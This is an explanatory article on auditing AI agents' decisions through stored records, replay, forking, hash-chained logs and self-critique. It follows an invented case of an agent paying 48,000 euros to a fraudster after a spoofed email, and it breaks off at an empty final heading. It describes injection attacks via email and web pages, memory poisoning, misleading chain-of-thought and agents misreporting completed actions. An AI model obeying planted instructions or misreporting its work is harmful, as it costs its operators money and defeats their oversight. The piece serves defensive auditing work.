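# Decision replay and adversarial self-critique as ways to audit autonomous AI decisions

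## What decision records, replay and self-critique are

Decision replay and adversarial self-critique are two ways to audit decisions an autonomous AI system has already made. In decision replay, an auditor uses a stored record of the decision either to reconstruct what happened or to run the same input through a model again. In adversarial self-critique, the auditor asks the system, or a copy of it, for the strongest case against its own decision. Both methods require a person to read far less than an ordinary review does, and both depend on what someone arranged to store while the system was running.

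Stored records matter more now that people watch AI systems less closely. When these systems worked as assistants, the person using them could often reconstruct a decision from memory. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls that person "the implicit audit trail". When an incoming email triggers an agent that finishes within seconds, no one watches it work, so later investigators have only what the surrounding software recorded.

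### Agents and the software around them

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up an account or pay a bill by itself. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude AI models, explains that in a *tool call* the model produces a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. A request to pay a supplier, for example, would name the payment tool and give an amount and an account number. The model then uses the result to produce its next step, and the process repeats until the task ends.

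The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and keeps its records. At each step, it may give the model the full history of the task or a shortened version. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Auditing an agent also means auditing both, because a bad payment may come from the model's judgement or from a harness that cut the crucial warning out of a long document before the model received it.

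A *transcript* is the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. The reasoning is the model's *chain of thought*, the text it generates to reason before it answers or acts. Even a complete transcript can mislead an auditor about what happened outside it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the database may hold no reservation.

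### An invented payment

In an invented example, a manufacturer lets an agent pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent's standing instructions require it to match each invoice to a purchase order. If a supplier's bank details have changed in the past 30 days, the agent must also hold the payment until a member of staff has phoned the supplier. Payments below 50,000 euros need no human approval.

On a Monday, an email arrives in the name of a supplier of pump parts. It gives a new account number and says, "Your accounts team has already confirmed this change by telephone." The agent enters the new number in the supplier file. On Thursday, the supplier sends a genuine invoice for 48,000 euros. The agent matches it to a purchase order, looks up the supplier file, notes in its chain of thought that the bank details are "on file and confirmed", and sends the money. Three weeks later, the supplier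 asks why it hasn't been paid.

### What a record of the payment has to hold

The company will have an audit log, which is a list of events with their times and the accounts that caused them. Its entry for the payment might read "Thursday, 14:02, agent service account, transfer of 48,000 euros, automatic approval, completed." The entry is accurate, but it doesn't help the finance director understand why the money went to a stranger. TechTarget, a trade publication, makes a similar distinction between an audit trail, which shows what happened, when, who did it and what approval it had, and a "decision trail", which must also preserve the evidence available, the data the AI used, the rule that applied and the owner of the final decision.

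A *decision record* is what the harness and the systems around it store about one decision: input, context, model and software versions, output and effects. Proposals for its contents overlap a good deal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight questions a reviewer should be able to answer: why the agent acted, which source, model, memory, permission and tool it used, who approved the action, and what changed as a result. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) adds the model's settings, any estimate of its confidence, and the decision rule that turned its output into an action. For the 48,000 euros, the record would need roughly the following.

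| Part of the record | Content in the invoice case | What the auditor can establish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The invoice as it reached the agent, and the event that started the run | Which request the agent was acting on |
| Retrieved documents | Monday's email, the purchase order, the supplier file as it stood on Thursday | Whether signs of the recent change were in front of the model |
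| Instructions | The standing instructions in the version then in force, with the 30-day rule | Whether the agent broke a rule or never received it |
| Model and software versions | The model's exact identifier and settings, the harness version, the tool definitions | Which system to run again |
| Reasoning | The text before the payment, including "on file and confirmed" | What grounds the model stated at the time |
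| Tool calls and results | Monday's change to the supplier file, Thursday's lookup, the payment request, the bank's reply | The order of events, and the step that changed the account number |
| Approval | The 50,000-euro limit, and the fact that no person signed | On whose authority the money left |
| Effect | The bank's confirmation, and whether the bank can still recall the transfer | What actually changed in the world |

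Several of these entries are harder to keep than they look. For example, staff will have corrected the supplier file by the time anyone investigates, so a link to the current file is worthless as evidence. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a pointer to the "current" state of a code repository fails in the same way, because the state will change before the review. The record needs a copy of the supplier file as it was on Thursday, or a reference tied to that version's exact content.

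Jarmak also separates observations from interpretations. The bank's reply is an observation, while the model's statement that the details were "confirmed" is an interpretation. If a harness records both as "messages", a later reader may mistake the interpretation for a fact. Jarmak also points out that if an agent sends the same payment instruction twice, a transcript usually cannot establish whether the payment service executed it twice, so the evidence has to come from the bank's side.

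The parts of a decision record must also be linked. According to *DNative-Twin* (2026), existing records rarely preserve what a system observed, how it acted and the authority behind the action as one connected record. In the invoice case, the email is on a mail server, the account change in the bookkeeping software, the 30-day rule in a configuration file and the transfer at the bank. Without shared identifiers, an investigator has to guess which records belong together.

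*NovaFabric* (2026) notes that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, FINOS's guidance for financial firms, distinguishes records that are hard to alter from records whose alteration an outside party can detect. Only the second kind lets a bank's auditor check the file without taking the operator's word for it. FINOS does not recommend the full record for every use, because detailed reasoning costs money to generate and store, and stored customer data can leak. For low-stakes work under human supervision, its lowest tier keeps little more than basic security events.

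### Why an explanation written afterwards is not a record

The finance director's quickest option is to ask the agent why it paid. The agent will give a fluent answer, but it will generate that answer three weeks after the event, perhaps using a newer version of the model, from whatever part of the transcript the harness supplies. Nothing ties the answer to the processing that led to the payment on Thursday. It may be correct, and it may point the auditor to the right email, but it is still a hypothesis. Jarmak therefore distinguishes re-evaluating a decision on its recorded inputs from asking for a retrospective rationale, and FINOS advises firms to capture decision information as it occurs instead of reconstructing it later.

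The stored chain of thought is better evidence than this, because it existed before the payment was made. But it may lack *faithfulness*, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what caused the decision. Perhaps the entry in the supplier file did cause the payment, or perhaps the sentence about the telephone call did, and "on file and confirmed" was just a plausible phrase to put before a payment the model would have made anyway. Reading the text more closely will not settle which. The text may also be unavailable, since, as FINOS notes, some providers hide a model's internal reasoning from their customers.

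### Playback, re-execution and counterfactual replay

Engineers use the word "replay" for three operations that answer different questions.

*Playback* means rebuilding a past run from stored model and tool responses, without calling the model again, to find out what happened. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes how the program around the model runs again and receives the stored response whenever it makes a request that matches a stored one. No new payment goes out, because the bank's reply comes from storage too. An investigator can stop the run just before the transfer and check what the model had in its input, including whether the 30-day rule and the date of the account change were there. If the records are complete, playback gives the same result every time because every response is stored, so it doesn't show what the model would do if it received the same invoice tomorrow.

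That takes *re-execution*, in which the auditor sends the recorded input to a model again and compares the new output with the old to see whether the same thing would happen again. A model's output can vary between runs on identical input, so one repetition is weak evidence. The auditor might run Thursday's input 20 times, with a dummy in place of the real payment tool, and count how often the agent pays. If it pays in 19 of the 20 runs, the fault is systematic. If it pays in one, the error is rarer, although an agent that failed at that rate and received 200 such emails a year would still make about ten of these payments. Re-execution also needs the original model. Once the provider has changed or withdrawn it, the auditor is testing a successor, and the results may not hold for the original.

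*Counterfactual replay* is re-execution with one recorded item changed, to test whether the decision depended on that item. The auditor deletes the sentence about the telephone call, changes nothing else, and runs the input another 20 times. A fall from 19 payments to two would be strong evidence that the sentence affected the decision. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, lists other interventions, including forcing a different action, replacing the result of a tool call and swapping the model from a chosen step onward.

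Shah intervenes because the step that carries out a harmful action is often not the step that decided on it. In his example, a customer's message tricks a support agent into issuing a refund, and the call to the refund tool executes a choice made one step earlier. Similarly, in the invoice case, Monday's change to the supplier file may have determined Thursday's transfer, even though the transfer looks like the error. The auditor tests this by replaying from Monday, keeping everything before the changed step as recorded and rerunning only the later steps. Jarmak adds that the new run must form a separate branch, since overwriting the original events would destroy the evidence.

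Counterfactual replay also offers some check on whether the chain of thought is faithful. If the reason given in the chain of thought is the supplier file, but the payment stops only when the telephone sentence is removed, the stated reason was at best incomplete. When removing an item changes nothing, that is weaker evidence that the item played no part, because two items may each be enough to trigger the payment. An auditor who removed them only one at a time would then wrongly clear both.

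### Adversarial self-critique

Replay cannot show whether the payment was right, because an agent can consistently make the same mistake, such as paying a fraudster in 20 runs out of 20. In *adversarial self-critique*, the auditor tests the judgement itself by asking the model, or a copy of it, to make the strongest case against its own decision. For the invoice, the auditor might ask it to argue that the payment should not have gone out, and to cite the document or rule behind each objection. A good critique would compare the date of the account change with the 30-day rule and point out that the only evidence for a telephone call was the email that asked for the change.

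Self-correction is a different task, in which the model tries to improve its answer by finding a fault and then repairing it. A poor result may come from failure at either step. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) separates the two, using an auditing step that examines the agent's reasoning without producing alternative answers and leaves the repair for later. An auditor mostly needs the fault identified, because a person can check a specific objection, while a better payment decision would not bring back the 48,000 euros.

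In self-critique, a copy of the same model may well repeat the original mistake because it has the same training. A model from another developer may have different blind spots, but Song (2026) cautions in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that a different model does not guarantee different errors. Song also treats independence of model and independence of context as separate properties of a reviewer.

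An auditor can vary the context of a review without changing models. *Same-context review* is self-review in the conversation in which the model made the decision. *Fresh-context review* is review by the same model in a new conversation that holds only the material under review. Song (2026) defines a version in *Cross-Context Review* in which the new session receives the finished work and a standard review prompt, but none of the history, intermediate reasoning or original instructions. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, agreement is the easy continuation when earlier choices remain in the context, and a new context is useful because it is independent, even though it is no smarter. Models also tend to judge actions more leniently when the actions are presented as their own, which *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines.

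*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) adds a practical argument for running the critique outside the agent's own conversation. Once the agent has stopped, an instruction to check its work has no further effect, but a separate process can still reopen the run.

A drawback of a fresh context is that someone must choose what goes into it. A reviewer that receives only the payment order has a valid purchase order and a registered account number, and finds nothing to object to. It can detect the fault if it also receives the email, the history of the supplier file and the 30-day rule. But if it receives the agent's chain of thought as well, it also gets the reassuring phrase "on file and confirmed". Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends giving the reviewer the changes and the criteria for judging them, but not the reasoning that produced them. For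 payments, the criteria would have to include the company's rules, which is one more reason to store those rules with the decision.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A reviewer, human or machine, can make two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of faulty decisions that the reviewer passes as sound (false negatives). The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound decisions that the reviewer flags as faulty (false positives). Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments in a month and ten are faulty, including the one for 48,000 euros. A reviewing model flags eight of the ten, so its miss rate is 20%. It also flags 50 of the 990 sound payments, a false alarm rate of about 5%. The finance department then has 58 flagged payments to check, of which only eight, about one in seven, are faulty. When faults are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged decisions are sound.

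Neither rate means much without the other. A reviewer that flags every payment has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Adversarial prompts encourage this kind of over-flagging because they require objections whether or not any exist. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that a reviewer prompted to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and suggests restricting it to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

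How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The instructions in *ReplayRCA* (2026) count two errors against its AI supervisor, which must decide whether to interrupt an agent before an irreversible action: stopping an agent that was going to succeed, and letting one make a mistake. For the manufacturer, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because the miss cost 48,000 euros and a false alarm only requires a telephone call to a supplier.

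The miss rate is harder to measure because someone has to know which decisions were faulty. In live accounts, a missed fraud looks like any other completed payment until the supplier complains. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves, as Song did in code and documents.

### Why auditors want both methods

Agents already produce more work than people can read. In software, where agents have spread furthest, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer at the company grew by 200% in a year, and that customers say many proposed changes are skimmed rather than read closely. A company with thousands of agent-made payments has the same problem. Self-critique can be run on every transcript to produce a short list of objections for a person to review. Replay alone can't do this, because someone must first choose which decision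 to replay.

But a critique is also text that a model wrote after the event, so it deserves the same caution as the agent's answer to the finance director. The objection that the payment broke the 30-day rule holds only if the auditor finds the rule in the stored instructions and the date of the change in Thursday's supplier file. Playback supplies both. If the critic also claims that the sentence about the telephone call led the agent to pay, counterfactual replay can test that claim. Without the stored file and instructions, the auditor can only compare one model's account of the payment with another's.

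## Replaying an AI agent from its event log

Most agents keep their state in several places. The standing instructions are in a configuration file, the recent tool calls are in the harness's memory, and the results are in a database. A separate log records some of this. *The Log is the Agent* describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program for running agents. ActiveGraph instead treats the log as the authoritative record and computes the agent's state from it.

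Engineers call this *event sourcing*, and it was an established technique in data systems before anyone applied it to agents. A bank balance works the same way: it is the result of applying every deposit and withdrawal in order, so anyone with the complete list can work out the balance on any past date. ActiveGraph's log is append-only, which means that software may add an event at the end but may not change or delete an earlier one. If S₀ is the empty starting state and eᵢ is the event at position i, the state after that event is

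Sᵢ = apply(Sᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where *apply* is a fixed rule for updating the state. To recover the supplier file as it stood on Thursday, an investigator starts from S₀ and stops at the last event before the payment. Nobody needs to have saved a copy of the file. But this works only if every change passes through the log, so a clerk who edits the file directly in the bookkeeping software makes the computed version wrong.

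*L3M* (2026) applies the same idea to the model's input. Its harness computes that input from the log alone, and only one process may add entries to the log, so the events have a definite order.

### The invoice as six log entries

Each ActiveGraph event has an identifier, a type, a time, some content, the actor that produced it and, in most cases, a pointer to the event that triggered it. Pieces of code, which ActiveGraph calls *behaviours*, run in response to particular changes in the state, with no central script setting their order. Each behaviour calls a model or a tool if it needs to and adds the results to the log as new events.

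With the document lookups left out, the log of the 48,000-euro payment might contain these events.

| Event | Type | Actor | Caused by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Supplier file changed | Agent | 41, Monday's email | Old and new account numbers |
| 97 | Invoice received | Mail server | None | 48,000 euros for pump parts |
| 98 | Model request | Agent | 97 | Full input, model identifier, hash c41f |
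| 99 | Model response | Model | 98 | "On file and confirmed", with an instruction to pay |
| 100 | Payment request | Agent | 99 | 48,000 euros to the new account |
| 101 | Payment response | Bank | 100 | Completed |

The "caused by" column leads back from event 101 to the invoice and stops there. Monday's change affected the payment by another route, because event 98 included the supplier file that event 45 had altered. The investigator finds that link by searching the log for the last event that changed the file.

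### How playback avoids calling the model

Before making the request in event 98, the harness gathers the standing instructions, messages, model identifier, tool definitions and required answer format. It normalises them, writing them in a standard form so that the same request always produces the same string. It then computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of that string. Identical strings always have the same hash, and changing even one character produces a completely different one. When the model answers, the harness records the answer in event 99 under the request's hash.

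During playback, the behaviour that reacts to invoices runs again and rebuilds its request. The harness computes the hash, finds it in the log and returns the text of event 99. It handles tool calls similarly, using a key made from the tool's name and arguments.

The agent may look up the same supplier twice, once before Monday's change and once after it, using the same tool and arguments. Both lookups then have the same key but different results, so the replay software must also keep track of which lookup came first.

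Playback can also go wrong if the surrounding code behaves differently the second time. Suppose one behaviour labels each payment with the number of days since the supplier's account last changed. If the code reads the computer's clock, a payment labelled "three days" on Thursday will be labelled "45 days" when an auditor replays the run six weeks later. ActiveGraph therefore requires behaviours to take the time from the recorded event, and it forbids them to generate their own random numbers or to contact outside systems except through logged calls. It doesn't enforce these rules when a programmer writes the code, so a violation may go unnoticed until someone replays the run.

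### Strict and permissive replay

ActiveGraph uses permissive replay by default when it loads a run. It copies the recorded events and returns a stored response wherever a request's hash matches. If someone has edited the agent's instructions since Thursday, the model request has a new hash that matches nothing in the log, so the harness re-executes the request by calling the model and recording a new answer. The mismatch shows the auditor which requests the edit affected, but permissive replay misses the faulty day count because it copies the old label instead of recomputing it.

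Strict replay runs every behaviour again and compares each new event with the recorded one. At the first difference, it stops with an error that names the event. It would catch the day count, and it should also catch a log with a missing event or code that now produces different events.

*The Log is the Agent* calls a successful strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible". This does not prove that the decision was right, since the replay reproduces the payment to the fraudster as exactly as it would a correct one. It also does not show whether the recorded answer was typical or a fluke, because the replay succeeds either way.

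The replay also does not explain why the model decided to pay. "Caused by 98" means only that the request triggered the response. That request contained the invoice, the supplier file and the standing instructions, and the log does not show which of them led to the decision. The paper rates ActiveGraph's provenance as "total", which is fair for the links between events, but those links do not show how the model used its input.

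In *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, a follow-up to his ActiveGraph paper, Nakajima (2026) points out that strict replay can also miss when an outcome depends on the order in which behaviours run. Suppose a company's fraud check and payment behaviour both react to a new invoice. If the payment behaviour runs first, the money leaves before the check has raised a warning. ActiveGraph handles events in order of arrival, so each replay repeats the original order and passes. The company might discover the fault only after a software update makes the two behaviours run in parallel.

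### Forking the run at a chosen event

A *fork* copies the log up to a chosen event and then continues as a separate run with its own log. Suppose the auditor forks the invoice run at event 97 and makes one change to the harness, which now puts the date of the last account change next to the account number. Everything up to event 97 comes from the log, without new model or tool calls. The next model request contains the added date, so its hash matches nothing in the log and the harness must call the model.

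The model's new output might be that the account changed three days ago and that staff must phone the supplier. The fork would then contain a hold where the original has a payment. ActiveGraph can compare the two runs and list the objects and relations that differ, so the auditor doesn't have to read both logs in full. Forking also avoids repeating the earlier steps. In the paper's example, changing a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run requires rerunning only the steps from 150 onwards. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly creates a new file for each rewind, with a header that identifies the original run and the step where the new branch began.

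The fork does not change the real bank account, and the money is still gone. If the auditor left the real payment tool connected and the model decided to pay again, the company could lose another 48,000 euros. Nakajima also treats a fork made between events 100 and 101 as unsafe to continue, because it contains a payment request without a reply, and the bank may have paid, refused or still be processing it. A fork made after event 101 can continue as long as the harness supplies the bank's stored reply and never resends the request.

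Jarmak demonstrated the same danger with a workflow that merges code. She stopped a simple version after it had requested a merge but before it had recorded the result. On restart, it requested the merge again and reported success. Another version, which recorded the planned merge before requesting it, made only one request, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. The failed run was more useful as evidence because it showed that the outcome was uncertain. If the outside service supports it, the harness can also attach the same identifier to every attempt at an action, so that a bank, for example, recognises the second instruction as a repeat.

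### What Nakajima tested

*The Log is the Agent* reports a demonstration in which an agent researched three companies for an investor. It produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs produced byte-identical logs. Both runs took their model and tool responses from recorded files supplied with the software, so no live model was involved. The demonstration shows that the recording and lookup machinery works, but the paper does not measure whether it helps investigators find faults faster. The paper also argues, without testing it, that forking would help agents that modify their own instructions. According to the paper, ActiveGraph must replay even a million-event log in full, and how to order events when several systems write at once remains unresolved.

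The follow-up used a larger set of 5,540 logs from experiments with simulated players. Nakajima examined all 317,296 points where one could cut a log to start a fork. Rebuilding the state worked at every point, but continuing the run was unsafe at 36,251, because the cut left a model request without its response. Another 120,969 were safe only if the software reused the stored responses instead of calling the model again. The remaining 160,076 were safe, but at those points the run had not yet made any outside request that the software recognised.

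The same data contained 121 forks that ActiveGraph had made. All 16,625 events copied into them matched the originals, but none of the copied sections included a model call. Nakajima therefore built one more test, run offline with a stand-in for the model, in which a fork reused a stored answer instead of calling the model again. All of this evidence comes from ActiveGraph and related software, and none of it involves a real incident.

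### State that ordinary logs leave out

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that many failures occur when the harness moves information from one store to another. Ordinary logs record prompts and tool calls but omit most of these transfers.

| Missing state | What happens | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Context compaction | The harness replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary | The user's constraints before and after, and a link to the full text |
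| Memory writes | The harness saves material for later sessions | The source of the content, who wrote it and how far to trust it |
| Delegation | The agent gives part of the task to another agent | The task, material and permissions it passed on, and the result |
| Rollback | The harness returns to an earlier state after a failed attempt | Which copies of the files, conversation and memory it restored, and which outside effects remain |
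| Inference-server state | The server running the model keeps results from processing earlier text | An identifier for the stored results, or a note that the provider hides them |

Compaction is a serious problem for an auditor because it can remove the rule at issue. On ConPACT, a set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction methods preserved only 17% of the user's constraints on average. If a summary had dropped the 30-day rule before Thursday, a list of tool calls would look the same as if the agent had read the rule and ignored it.

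The state on the inference server is harder to observe. As a model processes text, the server saves intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid processing the same text again. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang) reports that results left in the cache by an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Request hashing can't detect this because the leftover results don't affect the request's hash. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open after a rollback.

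### A failure in five steps

Shah and Kathrotia trace these gaps through a chain of five failures. First, an agent reads a web page containing an instruction planted by an attacker. An ordinary log records the visit but doesn't label the text as untrusted. Because the page is long, the harness compacts the conversation, and the summary leaves out one of the user's constraints. Unless the log lists the constraints before and after compaction, the agent will later appear to have ignored a rule that was no longer in its input.

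Content from the web page then enters the agent's memory as a note. If the note has no source, it looks like any other note. In a later session the harness loads it, and the agent takes a prohibited action. An investigator who reads only that session finds the action and the note, but not the web page the note came from. Finally, the harness restores the files to an earlier state while the server keeps its cache from the abandoned steps. The files no longer show those steps, but the next decision may still depend on text that the harness has discarded.

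Once the investigator has the missing records, they can trace the action back to the note and the note back to the web page. The compaction record shows which constraint disappeared, and the rollback record shows that nobody reset the cache. Other researchers have measured several of these failures separately, but Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that no single benchmark yet covers the whole chain.

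The test of these records used 240 multi-step runs, half of them sound and half with a planted fault. It compared the records with other logs, including a log of tool calls and one that followed OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for describing what software does. Jarmak points out that two programs using this standard can agree that a model call took place but still be unable to reconstruct how it changed the agent's state.

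| Records available | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry | 76.7% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checked without a model | 8.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records and checks | 1.7% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the links between pieces of content cut the share of correctly traced runs from 98.3% to 48.3%, a larger drop than removing any other group of fields. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to expose. They have not tested the method on live production systems.

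### Hash chains and where to keep the log

Strict replay offers little protection against a careful forger, who can change event 99 and adjust every later event to match, leaving a log that still replays without error. A *hash chain* makes such changes easier to detect by storing in each entry the hash of the entry before it. In this example, each entry's own hash covers its content and that stored hash.

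| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay 48,000 euros to account ending 7731 | None | a3f1 |
| 2 | Bank reply: completed | a3f1 | 77c2 |
| 3 | Supplier reports that no money arrived | 77c2 | 09be |

If someone later replaces the account number in entry 1 with the supplier's real one, the entry's hash changes to, say, e5d0. Entry 2 still contains a3f1, so the mismatch exposes the edit. The forger could recalculate the hashes in all three entries, but the last one would no longer be 09be. An auditor would notice this only if they had kept a copy of 09be elsewhere.

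*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested tamper detection on logs of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tried. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry holds its hash. Adding a combined hash for each batch of 100 events exposed those changes too. But an operator might also keep two complete versions of the history and show a different one to each party. Because each version is internally consistent, the researchers detected the deception only when they had published the batch hashes on a public blockchain. They estimate that publication costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, and they consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

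The agent must not be able to write to the log. An agent with access to the company's files could damage its own record by accident or by following instructions in an email. A rollback could also erase the evidence if the log were part of the conversation that the harness restores. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep the log in a separate store and have the harness write the entries, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The same store counts how often the agent has used each approval. If that count were in the conversation, a rollback could reset it, and the agent could use one approval for two payments.

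Once an attacker controls a machine, Bindschaedler and colleagues cannot guarantee that its new entries in a protected log are true. An action that bypasses the recording software also leaves no entry, and a hash chain does not reveal that the entry is missing.

### What recording costs

The basic records are small and quick to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, an entry averaged 524 bytes and typically took between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds to write, or 81.6 microseconds for compaction. A run with 1,000 transfers would produce about half a megabyte, so a million such runs a day would fill about half a terabyte. Checking whether a summary still contains every constraint takes more computation because it needs an additional model call.

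These figures exclude the full text of prompts and documents, which the entries only point to. Playback needs that text, and for agents that operate a computer through its screen it also needs screenshots, which can add hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes over 1,000 transfers. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's chain of thought out of their records, partly for privacy and partly because providers' contracts may prohibit logging it. Their log could show that the agent requested the 48,000-euro payment, but it would not contain the phrase "on file and confirmed".

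An agent's memory also extends how long a company has to keep its records. If the agent saved a note on Monday that the supplier's new account was genuine, Shah and Kathrotia would require the company to keep the conversation that led to that note for as long as the note remains in memory.

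## Running a recorded decision again, unchanged and with one item altered

Replaying the stored responses reproduces Thursday's payment exactly, but only a fresh call to the model can show whether the agent would make it again. Before running that test, the auditor has to decide what should match. For example, the agent might send the 48,000 euros both times but never open the supplier file in the second run, even though it should have based its decision on that file.

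### What counts as the same decision

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared decisions and tool use separately on two invented financial tasks. In the compliance task, an agent reviewed a transaction alert and chose to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. It had tools for checking sanctions lists, customer profiles and risk scores. In the data task, the agent examined a faulty record and chose to repair, escalate or quarantine it. Each task had 50 cases. Seven models produced 2,957 runs in 12 combinations of model and task. The study ran each case eight times on local models and three times on models from outside providers.

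Khatchadourian calculated the share of cases in which every run agreed, with separate scores for the final decision, the set of tools the agent called, and the order of the calls, including repeats. A score of 84% on this measure is harder to reach than having 84% of runs match the first one.

| Task and model | Cases | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
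| Compliance: Qwen 2.5 7B | 50 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compliance: GPT-OSS 20B | 50 | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Compliance: Gemini Flash | 50 | 3 | 68% | 88% | 66% |
| Compliance: Gemini Pro | 44 | 3 | 68% | 59% | 41% |
| Compliance: Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Compliance: Claude Opus 4 | 50 | 3 | 72% | 98% | 44% |
| Data: Qwen 2.5 7B | 50 | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Data: GPT-OSS 20B | 50 | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
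| Data: Gemini Flash | 50 | 3 | 94% | 76% | 70% |
| Data: Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Data: Claude Opus 4 | 25 | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

In the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases but its order of tool calls in only 26%. Some of the variation in tool calls is probably harmless. In the compliance task, Sonnet used the same set of tools in every run of a case, so only the order or number of calls changed. However, in three compliance cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order every time and still reached different decisions.

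In all three runs of one data case, Sonnet quarantined a trade with a negative price, but it called the tool that refers a case to a person only in the first run. A company that compared only the labels would count three identical decisions, even though at most one would have reached a member of staff.

The number of runs also affects the scores. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, three independent runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. The models with eight runs per case therefore faced a harder test than those with three. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

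### Agreement created by the recording software

Some of the agreement may have come from the test software. When the software could not find a permitted decision in a model's output, it filled in the last label on the task's list, which was "investigate" for compliance and "quarantine" for data. The logs do not show which answers were defaults, so three unreadable outputs would count as unanimous. The three quarantines of the negative-price trade could therefore be defaults rather than the model's decisions. Khatchadourian acknowledges this and claims only that the *recorded* decisions agreed.

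The software also rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision changed, leaving the tool outputs empty. An auditor would need the outputs most in these cases, because a different tool result might explain the different decision. Without the outputs, nobody can check whether the evidence supported the answer. Khatchadourian calls this support "faithfulness" and includes the word in the test framework's name, but the study could not measure it.

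Two other details could mislead an auditor. Granite 3.3, which ran the compliance task as a text-only baseline, scored 100% on all three measures, but it called no tools in any of its 400 runs, so its tool scores came from comparing empty lists. The logs also listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the software never sent that setting to Anthropic. An auditor who trusted the logs would wrongly conclude that Claude varied despite a setting meant to prevent variation.

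### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next *token*, a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. In theory, the same input should then always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why hosted models can still produce different text from the same input.

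Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, 1,230 + 8 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model performs a huge number of such sums for each token.

Thinking Machines Lab found that results vary mainly because of changes in the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. To stay fast, the software splits its sums differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which neither the company nor its auditor controls. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add the numbers in an unpredictable order. This is not the main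 cause, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result each time.

Usually the rounding differences are too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

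That difference is harmless. In the invoice case, the near-tie might come just before the model writes either "confirmed" or "changed three days ago", and the rest of the reasoning would follow from whichever it wrote. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this is a particular problem in models that reason at length, because small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought. It also reports that the number and type of graphics processors affect the output.

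Software can remove the batch effect by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical. The change also made the software slower. On a smaller model, a test that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the best version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. But identical answers are still guaranteed only on the same hardware and software.

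This option is most useful to an auditor if the company was already using it on Thursday. A new run on the same setup should then reproduce the payment exactly, and any difference means something in the record or the software has changed. If the company switches it on only for the audit, the model will keep repeating one of its possible answers, and the auditor will not learn how often the live service would have given that answer.

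### How many identical runs are enough

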